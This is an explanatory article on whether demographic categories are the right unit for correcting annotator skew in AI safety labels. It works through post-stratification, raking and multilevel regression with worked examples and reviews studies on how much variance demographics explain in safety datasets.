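# Are demographic categories the right unit for correcting annotator skew?

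## What annotator skew is and how demographic correction works

Developers teach AI systems what counts as harmful, offensive or forbidden partly through human judgments. They pay people, called annotators, to read posts, look at images or compare chatbot answers, and then train a model to reproduce their judgments, called labels. Annotators seldom resemble the public that will use the system. They tend to be young and well educated, and many annotator pools each come from a single country. If people who differ in these ways also judge differently, the system learns different limits from the ones its users would have set.

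Researchers usually correct annotator skew with a method from opinion polling. They count annotators by age, gender, ethnicity, education or country, and bring their proportions into line with a census. It is less clear whether these are the right categories to count. Age and gender poorly predict how an individual will label an item, but a pool with the wrong mix of ages can still produce the wrong average.

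### From a label to a limit

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes in full how human judgments shape a model's behavior. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model by rewarding it for answers that people prefer. The team used a small model, Alpaca-7B, but released the data and code.

Annotators read a question and a chatbot's answer and checked the pair against 14 categories of harm, from hate speech and financial crime to "Controversial Topics, Politics". They marked the pair safe only if none of the 14 applied. They then compared two answers to the same question and ranked them twice, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. From the harm labels, the researchers fitted a cost model, a second neural network that scores any answer, with positive numbers for harmful answers and negative numbers for harmless ones. They then trained the chatbot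 to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost under a threshold, with a penalty that grew whenever the cost went over. The result is a learned constraint, a limit on an AI system's behavior that comes from human labels and not from a written rule. After that, nobody consults the annotators again, and the cost model is used in their place on questions none of them saw.

At some point many labels have to be combined into one verdict. The aggregation rule determines how, and it may be a mean, a majority vote or a threshold such as "unsafe if three in ten object". *Safe RLHF* applies part of this rule while fitting its cost model. For each answer, the training adds a penalty of −log σ(s·C), where C is the cost, s is +1 for a "harmful" label and −1 for a "harmless" one, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. If a share p of the labels on answers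 of some kind are "harmful", the cost that minimizes this penalty is log(p/(1−p)), which is zero when p is one half. The rankings also affect the cost, but this part of the training behaves much like a majority vote with a margin.

A hypothetical example shows why the make-up of the annotator pool matters. Half of a population is under 45, and 40 percent of that half would call a certain answer harmful, compared with 70 percent of the older half. Overall, 55 percent of the population would call it harmful, which gives a cost of about +0.20, and the answer is forbidden. If four in five annotators are under 45, only 46 percent of the labels are "harmful", the cost falls to −0.16, and the answer is permitted, even though no annotator was careless. A single borderline answer hardly changes the average cost, but a difference in the same direction across thousands of answers shifts the boundary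 between permitted and forbidden answers.

Later projects also reuse existing labels. *Safe RLHF* followed the annotation scheme of *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of safety judgments. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trained its cost model on harm labels from the same line of work.

### What counts as skew

Annotator skew is the difference between the labels a pool gives and the labels the target population would give, when that difference is caused by who is in the pool. In the invented case, it is the gap between 46 and 55 percent. The target population is the set of people whose judgments the developer wants the labels to represent, so the amount of skew depends on whom the developer chooses. *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models* (Shah, Schwartz and Hovy, 2019) makes this point about bias in general. A model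 can be biased in one application and unbiased in another because the people it is applied to are different. The paper also lists unrepresentative annotators separately from annotators who lack expertise or who hold stereotypes about the people they are judging. All three problems distort labels, but changing the mix of annotators directly remedies only the first.

An annotator pool can be demographically unbalanced without its judgments being skewed. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 annotators, most of them in the United States and the United Kingdom, made some 23,000 judgments about which of two actions was preferable in an everyday scenario. Every recorded demographic group favored actions displaying a given trait about equally often, so reweighting the pool by age or gender would change little. The result doesn't extend to countries with hardly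 anyone in the pool, or to annotator characteristics that nobody recorded.

The reverse can happen too, since a pool may be skewed for reasons that a census form doesn't record. Dai and colleagues started with about 200 candidates and kept the 70 who scored at least 90 percent against an answer key the researchers had written. Some of the rest were presumably careless or weak in English. Others may have disagreed with the researchers about what is harmful, and adjusting for age or gender would not restore their views. The team did not require complete agreement in its later quality checks, partly because that might introduce "additional biases from the research team".

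### Quotas and weights

A demographic category is a group defined by a recorded attribute, such as age band, gender or country. A stratum is one cell of the population, defined by one or more attributes, such as women over 55 with a university degree. The correction treats all annotators within a stratum as interchangeable.

A developer can apply the correction by recruiting to quotas, so that the pool has the right proportions from the start, or by reweighting the pool afterwards. The standard form of reweighting is post-stratification, which counts each annotator more if their group, or stratum, is scarcer in the pool than in the population, and less if it is more common. In the invented case, each older annotator would count two and a half times and each younger one five-eighths of a time, which restores the 55 percent, provided that the older annotators judge like older people in general.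 In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) reweighted by duplicating labels. If a population splits evenly into two types and the pool has six annotators of one type and three of the other, they include the labels from the three twice in the training data. Their strata can be behavioral as well as demographic.

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tested two demographic corrections on the same data. Both used sortition, which is selection by lot, as for a citizens' assembly. One used only the labels from a panel of 145 annotators drawn to match American adults on seven attributes, including religion and marital status. The other kept all the annotators and weighted each by the chance that the lottery would have picked them.

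The quotas applied to one attribute at a time, so a panel could have the right number of women and the right number of old people but too few old women. The researchers drew from PRISM, an international dataset of conversations with chatbots, and the panel that matched American proportions included people from several countries. A married Catholic of the right age could fill an American place while living abroad. This is hard to defend unless the seven attributes capture what matters for the labels.

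### How lopsided real pools are

The best-known public example of annotator skew is from 2022. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set values and collect data, reports that the annotators for an early Anthropic assistant were all in the United States. Of these, 68 percent were White, about 80 percent were 45 or under, and more than 70 percent had an undergraduate or master's degree. The company had looked for the most prolific workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. For Claude 3, the survey quotes a general statement about outside platforms and the tasks their workers do, with no demographic breakdown, and it reports a similar statement for Claude 4.

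Recent work still uses small annotator pools. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) trained safety classifiers partly on labels from six university students aged about 20 to 25. They came from several countries in North America, Europe and Asia, but were very similar in age and education. Weighting can't correct for this because the pool has no older annotators whose labels could be given more weight. The students labeled ambiguous prompts, on which an ensemble of filters was unsure. After a shared pilot of 30 prompts, each student labeled about 320 from a separate band of that uncertain range, so a single student decided each label on the prompts where reasonable people are most likely to disagree.

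A more telling case is one in which the developer tried hard to avoid the problem. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, collected preferences for Meta from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They gave the recruiting firm target proportions for age, gender, education and ethnicity. The targets were meant to reflect each country's users of generative AI, but the team had no ethnic breakdown of those users and used national figures instead. The first wave missed the targets by a wide margin. Annotators over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. The instructions were in English, which probably kept out people with less schooling in the other four countries. The team ran a second wave aimed at the missing groups and then selected a balanced subset of 2,215 people.

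| Share of annotators | Whole sample | Balanced subset |
|---|---|---|
| Men, India | 69.0% | 53.9% |
| Aged 55 or over, France | 7.7% | 17.3% |
| At least some graduate study, France | 50.1% | 48.0% |
| At most secondary school, United States | 8.2% | 9.4% |
| At most secondary school, India | 14.9% | 22.5% |

The subset matches its targets for age, gender and ethnicity to within five percentage points, or ten for the over-55s in France and Italy. The team gave up on matching education, and outside India the pool remained nearly as highly educated as before. Balancing also cut the American group from 672 people to 350. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating the subset as fully representative. Their figures describe who the annotators were, so we can't tell from them alone how far a better match would have moved the labels.

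Most safety datasets don't report enough information to draw up such a table. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) went through 1,062 candidate records and found eight datasets that reported both the annotators' demographics and their country or cultural background. In one of the eight, 97 percent of the annotators came from a single cultural zone, a set of countries with similar values and history.

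### What a correction is for

People who propose to correct an annotator pool may have different aims. The most common is to estimate the population's average judgment, such as the share of American adults who would call a given answer harmful. Sana and colleagues correct for this purpose. A demographic category is useful here if its groups differ on average and the pool has them in the wrong proportions. Disagreement within a group is not a problem, because it averages out with enough annotators. In the invented case, weighting by age corrects the average completely, even though guessing each person's label from age alone would be wrong 35 percent of the time.

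Census weights may do nothing to ensure that a particular group's views affect the final label. A group that makes up 3 percent of the population gets 3 percent of the weight, so a majority vote will override it just as easily. Saakyan and colleagues estimate that about one in ten items in the datasets they examined is unsafe by the values of some part of the world but would be labeled safe by annotation that ignores culture. To catch such items, a developer has to recruit more people from the relevant groups than their population share and keep their labels separate, or use an aggregation rule under which a minority's objection is enough to mark an item unsafe.

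Someone might also want to use demographic categories to predict what one person would say, so that a chatbot can adapt to its user or to fill in labels that an annotator never gave. This is a far more demanding use. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026), which studies how a language model judges when asked to answer as a member of a group, uses categories to describe how a group's labels are distributed, "not as proxies for individual perspectives". It cautions against using them to predict individual views, because describing the group to the model improved its judgments for groups whose views it already matched and made them worse for the rest.

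The best unit may therefore differ by purpose, and each finding about demographic categories has to be evaluated for the purpose it concerns. A category that predicts individuals' labels poorly may still correct an average well, and an accurate average doesn't show that a small group's views were considered.

Demographic categories have three main alternatives as the unit of correction. The first is the individual annotator, whose labeling pattern a model can learn from that person's earlier labels. The second is the annotator's values, such as moral commitments or views on free speech, which a questionnaire can measure directly, without using age or country as a proxy. The third is the latent cluster, a group of annotators who label alike regardless of their demographics, which an analyst identifies from the labels themselves.

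According to Saakyan and colleagues, earlier studies found that individual behavior and moral values predict safety labels better than demographics do, but both are expensive to collect. They are also harder to use for estimating an average, because the method of Eckman and colleagues requires each stratum's share of the population, from a census or a good survey. Statistical offices publish that share for women over 55, for example. Surveys of values provide similar figures for some values in some countries, but nobody has them for a cluster that exists only in one dataset's labels.

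## Statistical theory of when reweighting removes skew

Post-stratification uses two numbers for each stratum: P, the stratum's share of the population, and S, its share of the annotator pool. Each annotator in the stratum gets the weight

w = P / S

and the weighted mean of the labels replaces the plain mean. The rule is standard in survey work. Little (1993), in *Post-Stratification*, writes it in head counts, as rP/r_h for a stratum that contains r_h of the r respondents, which comes to the same thing up to notation.

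In a hypothetical pool, 80 percent of annotators are young and 20 percent are old, while the population is split evenly. If 40 percent of the young and 50 percent of the old would flag an item as harmful, the raw mean of the labels is 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.42, compared with 0.45 for the population. The pool therefore flags the item 3 percentage points too rarely. Weighting young annotators' labels by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and old annotators' labels by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 raises the mean to 0.45 and removes the bias.

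Yet age barely helps predict any one person's label here. Labels of 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.45 have a variance of 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475. Each group's mean lies 0.05 from the overall mean, so the variance between the groups is 0.05² = 0.0025, and age explains 1 percent of the variation in the labels. Knowing a person's age would not improve the guess, because "not harmful" is at least as good a guess as "harmful" for both groups.

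### The two parts of the error

The correction worked perfectly because the example assumed that old annotators label like old people in general. Without that assumption, each stratum has two means: m, the mean label from annotators of that kind, and μ, the mean label that everyone in the stratum would give. (Chance variation among the particular annotators comes later.) The raw mean is the sum of S·m over the strata, and the target is the sum of P·μ. Adding and subtracting the sum of P·m splits the difference:

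raw mean − target = Σ(S − P)m + Σ P(m − μ)

The sum on the left is the composition error. It comes from having the strata in the wrong proportions, and it is zero if S equals P everywhere or if every stratum has the same m. The sum on the right is the selection error, which arises when the people who take up annotation judge differently from others in their stratum. Reweighting replaces S with P, which sets the composition error to zero but leaves the selection error unchanged.

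In the example so far, the composition error is 0.3 × 0.40 − 0.3 × 0.50 = −0.03 and there is no selection error. Now suppose that old people as a whole would flag the item at a rate of 0.55, but those who sign up for online annotation flag it at 0.45, perhaps because they spend more time online and have seen worse content. The target is then 0.475 and the raw mean is 0.41, which is 6.5 points too low. Composition error accounts for 1.5 of those points and selection error for the other 5. Reweighting removes only the composition error, so it gives 0.425, which is still 5 points too low even though the weighted pool matches the census on age.

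Reweighting can even increase the total error, because the two errors can have opposite signs. Suppose old annotators flag the item at a rate of 0.50, while old people in general would flag it at 0.42. The target is 0.41 and the raw mean is 0.42, so the raw error is 1 point. The old annotators are too strict, which adds 4 points, but the pool has too few of them, which subtracts 3. Reweighting corrects only the shortage, so the weighted mean is 0.45, 4 points above the target.

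### When annotators differ from their own stratum

Survey researchers have long studied why people who answer surveys differ from those who don't, and Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, apply their reasoning to annotation. Labels are biased when people's propensity to do the labeling correlates with their propensity to give a certain label. In their example, a keen cyclist who is fed up with cars in the bike lane is more likely to accept a job labeling photographs of possible bike-lane violations, and also more likely to see violations in them. Weighting by age and gender would not remove the cyclist's influence. Eckman and colleagues say that weighting works only if the researchers have recorded the characteristics that drive both propensities.

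Statisticians call this condition "missing at random". *balance*, a guide to survey weighting that accompanies a software package from Meta (Sarig, Galili and Eilat, 2023), defines it as independence between taking part and the answer, given the recorded attributes. Among people of the same age, gender and so on, those who would flag an item must be as likely to annotate as those who wouldn't. If that holds, m equals μ on average in every stratum and the selection error disappears. The guide also requires positivity, which means that everyone in the target population must have some chance of being in the pool. For example, a survey of North America that reaches only people in the United States can't be made to represent Canadians, however much background information it collects on its respondents. When positivity fails in this way, calculating the weight P/S requires dividing by zero.

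Sarig and colleagues retell the standard cautionary tale of the 1936 *Literary Digest* poll. The magazine wrote to 10 million people and got about 2.4 million replies, from which it predicted that Alf Landon would easily beat Franklin Roosevelt, but Roosevelt won. The mailing list, built from subscribers, telephone lists and club memberships, underrepresented poorer voters, and weighting by income might have reduced that part of the error. But later research suggests that most of the error came from who replied. People who strongly disliked Roosevelt were more likely to return the form, and income weights would have left much of that difference in place.

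In annotation, an entry test like the one Dai and colleagues used, which favors people who agree with the researchers, could pull m away from μ in every stratum. False demographic answers have a similar effect. Eckman and colleagues note that some crowdworkers give them to protect their privacy. If 5 of the 20 annotators recorded as old are really young and flag the item at 0.40, the recorded group's mean is 0.475 instead of 0.50, and the weighted mean is about 0.44 instead of 0.45.

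Two other methods can break the link between taking part and labeling. One is to recruit more widely, ideally by drawing people at random from the population, which reduces both errors. Eckman and colleagues doubt that enough people want to label data for this to work. The other is to train annotators with more varied examples and feedback on their answers until their backgrounds affect their labels less. Training makes sense if the task has a right answer. But if the developer wants to know what the population finds offensive, training moves the labels toward the views of whoever wrote the instructions, and the annotators may agree with one another while their labels still differ from μ.

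The size of the selection error can't be measured from the labels alone, because the pool contains only people who took part and so offers no comparison with those who didn't. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) makes this point about samples in general and estimates the error in polls by using the eventual election result. Annotation has no equivalent result, but a developer could approximate one by paying a random sample of the population to label some of the same items and comparing the two sets of labels within each stratum.

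### Why small group differences survive averaging

A category that explains 1 percent of the variation has a negligible effect on one person's label, but it matters more when many labels are averaged, because individual differences cancel out while group differences remain. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, write each label as the sum of a baseline for the item, a deviation associated with the annotator's demographic profile, and an individual remainder that averages zero. If the remainders are independent and each has variance v, the mean remainder of n annotators has variance v/n. The average demographic deviation does not shrink as n grows, provided the mix of annotators stays the same.

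In the 80/20 pool, a single label has a standard deviation of about 50 points, so a 3-point bias is hard to detect. The mean of 100 labels has a standard error of 4.9 points, which is still larger than the bias. With 10,000 annotators in the same proportions, the standard error falls to half a point but the bias remains 3 points, so a conventional confidence interval will almost certainly exclude the true value. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

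His analysis rests on an exact identity for the error of any sample mean:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the answers across the population, and ρ is the correlation across the population between being in the sample and the answer a person would give. Random sampling keeps ρ close to zero. Without it, even a tiny correlation makes the estimate much less accurate, because the population is so much larger than the sample. Meng estimates that ρ was about −0.005 for reporting a vote for Donald Trump in the 2016 American presidential election. At that value, answers from 2.3 million people, 1 percent of eligible voters, are about as accurate as those from a simple random sample of 400.

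The same arithmetic applies to annotators. However large the 80/20 pool grows, its raw mean on the item is never more accurate than that of a random sample of about 275 people, since 0.2475/275 equals the squared bias of 0.0009. Weighting can make the estimate more accurate than that if the selection error is small.

Studies of annotators usually report how much variation a category explains. To judge what reweighting could do, one needs the gap between the groups, and for two groups of equal size the conversion is short. If the gap is d, each group lies d/2 from the overall mean and the variance between them is d²/4. The variance of a yes/no label with mean p is p(1 − p). For a share R of the variance,

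d = 2√(R × p(1 − p))

The bias of the 80/20 pool is 0.3 × d, because the old group falls short of its population share by 0.3. With p at 0.45:

| Share of within-item variance explained | Gap between the groups | Bias of the 80/20 pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 5 points | 1.5 points |
| 1% | 10 points | 3 points |
| 2% | 14 points | 4 points |
| 6.2% | 25 points | 7 points |

The last row uses the highest share of variance that Wang and colleagues found for any one demographic attribute in three datasets. The gap grows with the square root of the share, so a small share can go with a substantial gap. For the same share, the gap is larger when the group is smaller. If a group makes up 3 percent of the population and explains 1 percent of the variance, its members differ from everyone else by about 29 points, yet leaving the group out altogether would bias the average by less than 1 point.

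These conversions assume that the total variance is the variation among people judging the same item. If a study's total also includes the variation between mild and extreme items, the same 10-point gap will be a much smaller share of it. A share of variance also doesn't show the direction of a gap. For example, old people might be stricter than young people about profanity but more lenient about some other kind of content. Age would then explain some variance on every item, but the biases would partly cancel in the average over all items while remaining within each kind of content.

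### The cost of unequal weights

Weighting has a price even when all its assumptions hold. In the corrected pool, 20 old annotators supply half of the total weight, so the result depends heavily on which 20 they happen to be. The statistician Leslie Kish gave a formula for the loss, the effective number of annotators:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

For 80 annotators with a weight of 0.625 and 20 with a weight of 2.5, the weights sum to 100 and their squares to 156.25, so the effective sample size is n_eff = 100²/156.25 = 64. The weighted mean is about as noisy as a plain mean of 64 labels. According to Sarig and colleagues, the formula assumes that the labels are uncorrelated and equally variable, and that the weights are unrelated to the answers. None of these assumptions is exactly true when the groups differ, but that hardly matters here because the label variances in the two groups are 0.24 and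 0.25.

Duplicating labels, as the PAIR method does, loses as much precision as weighting them. In this example, an old annotator counts four times as much as a young one, so a developer would include each old annotator's label four times. The resulting file would have 160 labels but only the precision of 64 independent labels.

Whether removing the bias is worth the added variance depends on the mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance. For one item labeled once by each of the 100 annotators, the raw mean has a squared bias of 0.0009 and a variance of 0.0024, for a total of about 0.0033. The weighted mean has no bias but a variance of 0.0039, so the raw mean is the better estimate for a single item. Weighting gives the lower error from around 160 annotators per item, or from around 27 if the gap between young and old is 25 points. Few datasets have that many labels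 per item. The three that Wang and colleagues used have 81, 33 and 9 on average.

Weighting becomes more accurate than not weighting once errors average over many items. If young and old annotators differ by the same 10 percentage points on each of 100 items and the chance errors are independent, the average flagging rate has a mean squared error of 0.0009 without weights and 0.00004 with them. Averaging removes almost all the noise, but without weights the bias remains. Training is closer to this case than to the single-item one. Eckman and colleagues point out that developers usually collect labels to learn patterns that carry over to new cases, and seldom to estimate the share of people who object to one particular post. A model that fits thousands of labels averages over similar items, so a consistent bias affects what it learns more than the noise on any one item does.

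Chance errors aren't fully independent when the same people label every item. An annotator who is lenient on the first post is probably lenient on the hundredth, so labelling more posts doesn't average out that leniency. Suppose annotators in the same stratum differ in their overall flagging rates with a standard deviation of 15 points. With 100 annotators, as the number of items grows, the mean squared error settles at 0.0011 without weights and 0.0004 with them, so weighting still helps. With eight young annotators and two old ones, it settles at 0.0032 without weights and 0.0035 with them, so weighting remains slightly worse however many items they label. Two old annotators are too few to represent half the population, and recruiting more of them would help.

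Weighting reduces precision even when there is no bias to correct. If young and old annotators flagged every item at the same rate, weighting by age would still cut the effective sample from 100 annotators to 64. An attribute is worth including only if it is associated with both participation and the labels. Sarig and colleagues therefore advise leaving out attributes unrelated to the answers. The software can't identify these attributes on its own because it builds the weights without using the answers.

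Meng's identity gives a general form of the trade-off. Unequal weights multiply the error by a factor that depends on how much they vary. In this pool the factor is 1.25, the square root of 100/64. Good weights also reduce the correlation between an annotator's influence on the result and their answer, but they must reduce it by more than a fifth to lower the overall error. A common compromise is to cap the largest weights, which is called trimming. Capping the old annotators' weight at 2 leaves a bias of 0.6 points and raises the effective number of annotators from 64 to 73.

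### More attributes, fewer annotators per cell

The selection error depends on how the analyst defines the strata, so a finer division can sometimes remove it. In the second version of the example, old annotators flagged the item at 0.45 and old people in general at 0.55. Education could explain the whole difference if old people without a degree flag the item at 0.60 and everybody else flags it at 0.40, and if three-quarters of the old annotators have degrees, compared with one-quarter of old people in general. Annotators and the population would then flag the item at the same rate within each combination of age and education. Dividing the strata by education as well as age therefore turns the selection error into composition error, which weights can remove.

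| Cell | Annotators | Population share | Flagging rate | Post-stratification weight | Raking weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, degree | 60 | 25% | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Young, no degree | 20 | 25% | 0.40 | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| Old, degree | 15 | 12.5% | 0.40 | 0.83 | 1.25 |
| Old, no degree | 5 | 37.5% | 0.60 | 7.50 | 6.25 |

Full post-stratification gives the right answer, 0.475, but five people carry three-eighths of the weight and the effective number of annotators falls to 30. Each further attribute multiplies the number of cells. Two genders, six age bands, five levels of education and five ethnic groups make 300 cells, and a pool of 100 annotators leaves at least 200 of them empty. A nearly empty cell may be worse than an empty one, because an analyst can overlook it. If one annotator in a pool of 1,000 is the only one in a cell with 5 percent of the population, that person gets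 a weight of 50, and the pool's effective size drops to about 294.

Raking avoids small cells by matching one attribute at a time. In this pool, it first multiplies the weights of young annotators by 0.625 and those of old annotators by 2.5, so that each age group has half of the total weight. Graduates then hold 75 percent of the weight but make up 37.5 percent of the population, so raking halves their weights and multiplies those of non-graduates by 2.5. This second step usually upsets the age balance, so raking alternates between age and education until the changes become negligible. Here it finishes after one round because the same proportion of young and old annotators have degrees.

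Raking needs only the population's total for each attribute, which is often all that is available, but it doesn't recover how the attributes combine. In the population, old people are much less likely than young people to have a degree. The pool has no such difference, and raking doesn't introduce one, so old people without degrees get 31 percent of the weight when they should have 37.5. The raked mean is 0.4625, a little over a percentage point too low. Raking would remove the whole bias if age and education each shifted the flagging rate by a fixed amount, whatever the other attribute. It doesn't here because the stricter judgments come from one combination of age and education. For this reason, Sarig and colleagues advise against using raked weights to draw conclusions about a subgroup. The quotas of Sana and colleagues have the same weakness.

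| Correction | Remaining bias | Effective number of annotators | Mean squared error, one item |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 points | 100 | 0.0066 |
| Weights for age | 5 points | 64 | 0.0063 |
| Raking on age and education | 1.25 points | 37 | 0.0067 |
| Post-stratification on both together | 0 | 30 | 0.0080 |

On one item, the crude correction for age alone is narrowly the best of the four, and full post-stratification is the worst. Over many items, the bias matters more, and the ranking reverses if the annotators' personal leniency is modest.

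Multilevel regression with post-stratification tries to use small cells without trusting them too much. Little's *Post-stratification* prepared the ground by showing that the ordinary weighted mean is also the estimate one gets from a simple Bayesian model of the answers. An analyst can then think of post-stratification as estimating a mean for each cell and adding the means up in their population proportions, and can look for a better estimate than the cell's raw average. Gelman and Little (1997), in *Postratification into many categories using hierarchical logistic regression*, did this for American pre-election polls, with cells defined by state as well as by the usual demographic attributes. (Thomas Little, the coauthor, is not the Little of 1993.)

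The analyst first fits a regression that predicts the probability of a given answer from the attributes, with a separate effect for each age band, education level, state and so on. The model treats the effects for one attribute, such as state, as draws from a common distribution and estimates the spread of that distribution from the data. A cell with many respondents keeps roughly its own average, while a cell with few moves toward what the regression predicts from similar people. The analyst then multiplies each cell's estimate by the cell's share of the population and adds up the results. The cells can be very narrow. *Introduction to MRP* gives the example of middle-aged white women with a postgraduate education in California.

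A simplified calculation shows how strongly partial pooling can pull a small cell's estimate toward the regression's prediction. Three of the five old annotators without a degree flag the item, a rate of 0.60. Suppose the regression predicts 0.40 for people like them, and cells typically differ from its predictions by about 10 points. The variance of a single label is 0.24, so the cell's own average has a precision of 5/0.24, or about 21, and the prediction has a precision of 1/0.10², or 100. The average therefore gets 17 percent of the weight, and the estimate is 0.43. With 500 such annotators it would be 0.59. If the true rate is 0.60, the small cell's estimate has low variance but is 17 points too low, which also makes the population average too low. Partial pooling works well when the regression captures most of what distinguishes the cells, but poorly for a small group whose judgments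 are unlike those of other groups.

In polling, researchers have been able to check the results. Park, Gelman and Bafumi (2004), in *Bayesian Multilevel Estimation with Poststratification*, applied the method to national polls from 1988 and 1992 and compared its estimates for each state with the votes cast there. To use it on labels, a developer needs the population share of every cell, as in full post-stratification, and a regression that fits the kind of content being labeled. The model also estimates a rate for cells with no annotators by extrapolating from the annotators in the data. If the old people who avoid annotation work judge differently from those who do it, the model will estimate the wrong group's rate, however good the regression and the census figures are.

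## Observational studies of how much variation categories explain

Studies nearly always report that age, gender, ethnicity or country explains a small share of variation. These shares can't be ranked as reported because researchers calculate them with different denominators.

### How a multilevel model divides the variation

Labels vary for several reasons at once. Some items are worse than others, some people are stricter than others, and a person may react to one particular item in an unusual way. A multilevel model estimates these sources separately. Saakyan and colleagues write the label that annotator i gives to item j as

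label = β₀ + uᵢ + vⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here β₀ is the overall average, vⱼ is how far the item lies above or below that average, uᵢ is the annotator's general strictness, and εᵢⱼ is the residual, or everything else about that label. Fitting the model gives a variance for each term. Several annotators must label each item, and each annotator must label several items, since otherwise a strict annotator looks the same as a harmful item.

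In D3, one of the datasets they analyzed, about 4,000 people in 21 countries rated how offensive texts were. The total variance in ratings is 1.97, of which 0.43 is between items, 0.43 is between annotators, and 1.11 is residual. The researchers then refit the model with the annotators' categories added. If strict annotators cluster in certain categories, the categories account for part of the difference in strictness, and the annotator variance falls.

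Adding cultural zones to the D3 model cuts the variance between annotators by about 0.022. This reduction is 5.2 percent of the variance between annotators, 1.5 percent of the variance within an item (annotators plus residual), and 1.1 percent of the total variance, which also includes the differences between mild and extreme items.

The method can miss differences between categories that depend on the content. It gives each category one coefficient for all items, so differences that run in opposite directions on different kinds of content can cancel in the coefficient and end up in the residual.

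For yes/no labels, the logistic version of the model works with the log-odds of a "harmful" label, and its residual variance is fixed at π²/3 (about 3.29) regardless of the data. Shares of variance from yes/no labels are therefore only roughly comparable with those from rating scales.

### Earlier estimates

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, studied how well a language model could imitate annotators from a description of them. They first measured how much of the variation in real annotators' labels such descriptions explain. Across existing datasets with subjective labels, demographic, social and behavioral attributes together explained less than 10 percent of the total variation, which includes differences between texts.

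Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, studied 6,920 English and Spanish tweets, each of which six people had labeled as sexist or not. They first fitted a model that treats every label as independent, even when many come from the same person. All the demographic coefficients were highly significant, including a tiny one for gender, but this kind of model greatly understates the uncertainty. Gender and age no longer had significant effects once the researchers added terms for the tweet, the annotator and the language. Differences by region and ethnicity remained, as did one for people who had only finished high school.

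The paper doesn't separately estimate how much of the variance demographic factors explain, although one of its main findings is that they account for about 8 percent. That figure is the share taken up by the residual, which is fixed at 3.29 in every logistic model. The estimated variances are 33.72 for tweets, 5.54 for annotators and 0.30 for languages, so the total including the residual is 42.85, and the residual makes up 7.7 percent of it. The results section does describe the 8 percent as the remainder left for "demographic variables and residual error". The estimates support the paper's other main finding, since the tweet itself accounts for 79 percent of the variation.

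The share of all variation that a category explains is a poor guide to the gap between its groups, as one of the study's coefficients shows. The odds of calling a tweet sexist were 0.63 times as high for annotators with only a high-school education as for those with a bachelor's degree. If half of the bachelor's group called a tweet sexist, about 43 percent of the high-school group would do so, after allowing for how widely annotators differ, which is a gap of 7 percentage points. Yet in a pool split equally between these two groups, education would explain only about 0.1 percent of all the variation, because the tweets differ so much from one another.

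| Study and data | Categories | Share explained | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and Collier, existing subjective datasets | Demographic, social and behavioral attributes | Under 10% | All variation |
| Mohammadi and colleagues, sexist tweets | Demographics and residual together | 8% | All variation |
| Wang and colleagues, three datasets | Highest single attribute in each | 6.2%, 1.7%, 2.6% | Within an item |
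| Saakyan and colleagues, mean of eight datasets | Age, gender, ethnicity | 5.25% | Between annotators |
| The same | Cultural zone | 5.08% | Between annotators |
| The same, DIVE only | Age, gender, ethnicity | 8.9% | Between annotators |
| The same, DIVE only | Age, gender, ethnicity | 2.4% | Within an item |
| The same, DIVE only | Age, gender, ethnicity | 1.9% | All variation |

The last three rows give a single result in different forms, calculated from the variances that Saakyan and colleagues report for DIVE, a set of AI-generated images. By the same conversion, demographics explain 0.2 percent of the within-item variance in D3, 0.8 percent in CREHate, 2.0 percent in CulturalFrames and 3.9 percent in DICES-990. These figures can be compared with those of Wang and colleagues, and they are similar in size.

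### Eight safety datasets

Saakyan and colleagues asked whether culture predicts safety labels beyond what the usual demographic attributes predict. They took their cultural zones from the Inglehart-Welzel map, which is based on the World Values Survey and places countries on two axes, from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression values. The zones don't always follow geography. The Philippines, for example, is in the Latin American zone.

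The table shows how much between-annotator variance fell when the researchers added each set of categories. An asterisk marks a result that was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Dataset | What annotators judged | Demographics | Zones | Zones added to demographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | AI-generated images | 8.9% | 2.6% | −0.3%* |
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in AI-generated images | 4.4%* | 18.4% | 18.5% |
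| PRISM | Their own chatbot conversations | 2.7% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| DICES-990 | Chatbot conversations | 7.4% | 7.6% | 6.5% |
| NLPositionality | Hate speech | 10.5%* | 1.7%* | 2.1%* |
| D3 | Offensive text | 0.8% | 5.2% | 4.8% |
| CREHate | Hate speech | 5.6% | 0.4%* | 1.1% |
| Severity | Kinds of harmful content | 1.6% | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| Mean | | 5.25% | 5.08% | 4.64% |

The averages for demographics and zones are nearly equal partly because they include results that were not significant, among them the largest figure for demographics. Among the six datasets with significant results for each, demographics cut the variance by an average of 4.5 percent and zones by 6.4 percent. Without CulturalFrames, the zone average drops to 3.2 percent. In that dataset, annotators from each culture rated a separate set of images, so a higher rate of reported stereotypes in one zone could mean that its annotators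 were stricter or that the image generators had portrayed that culture more crudely. PRISM has a similar problem, because each conversation has only one annotator.

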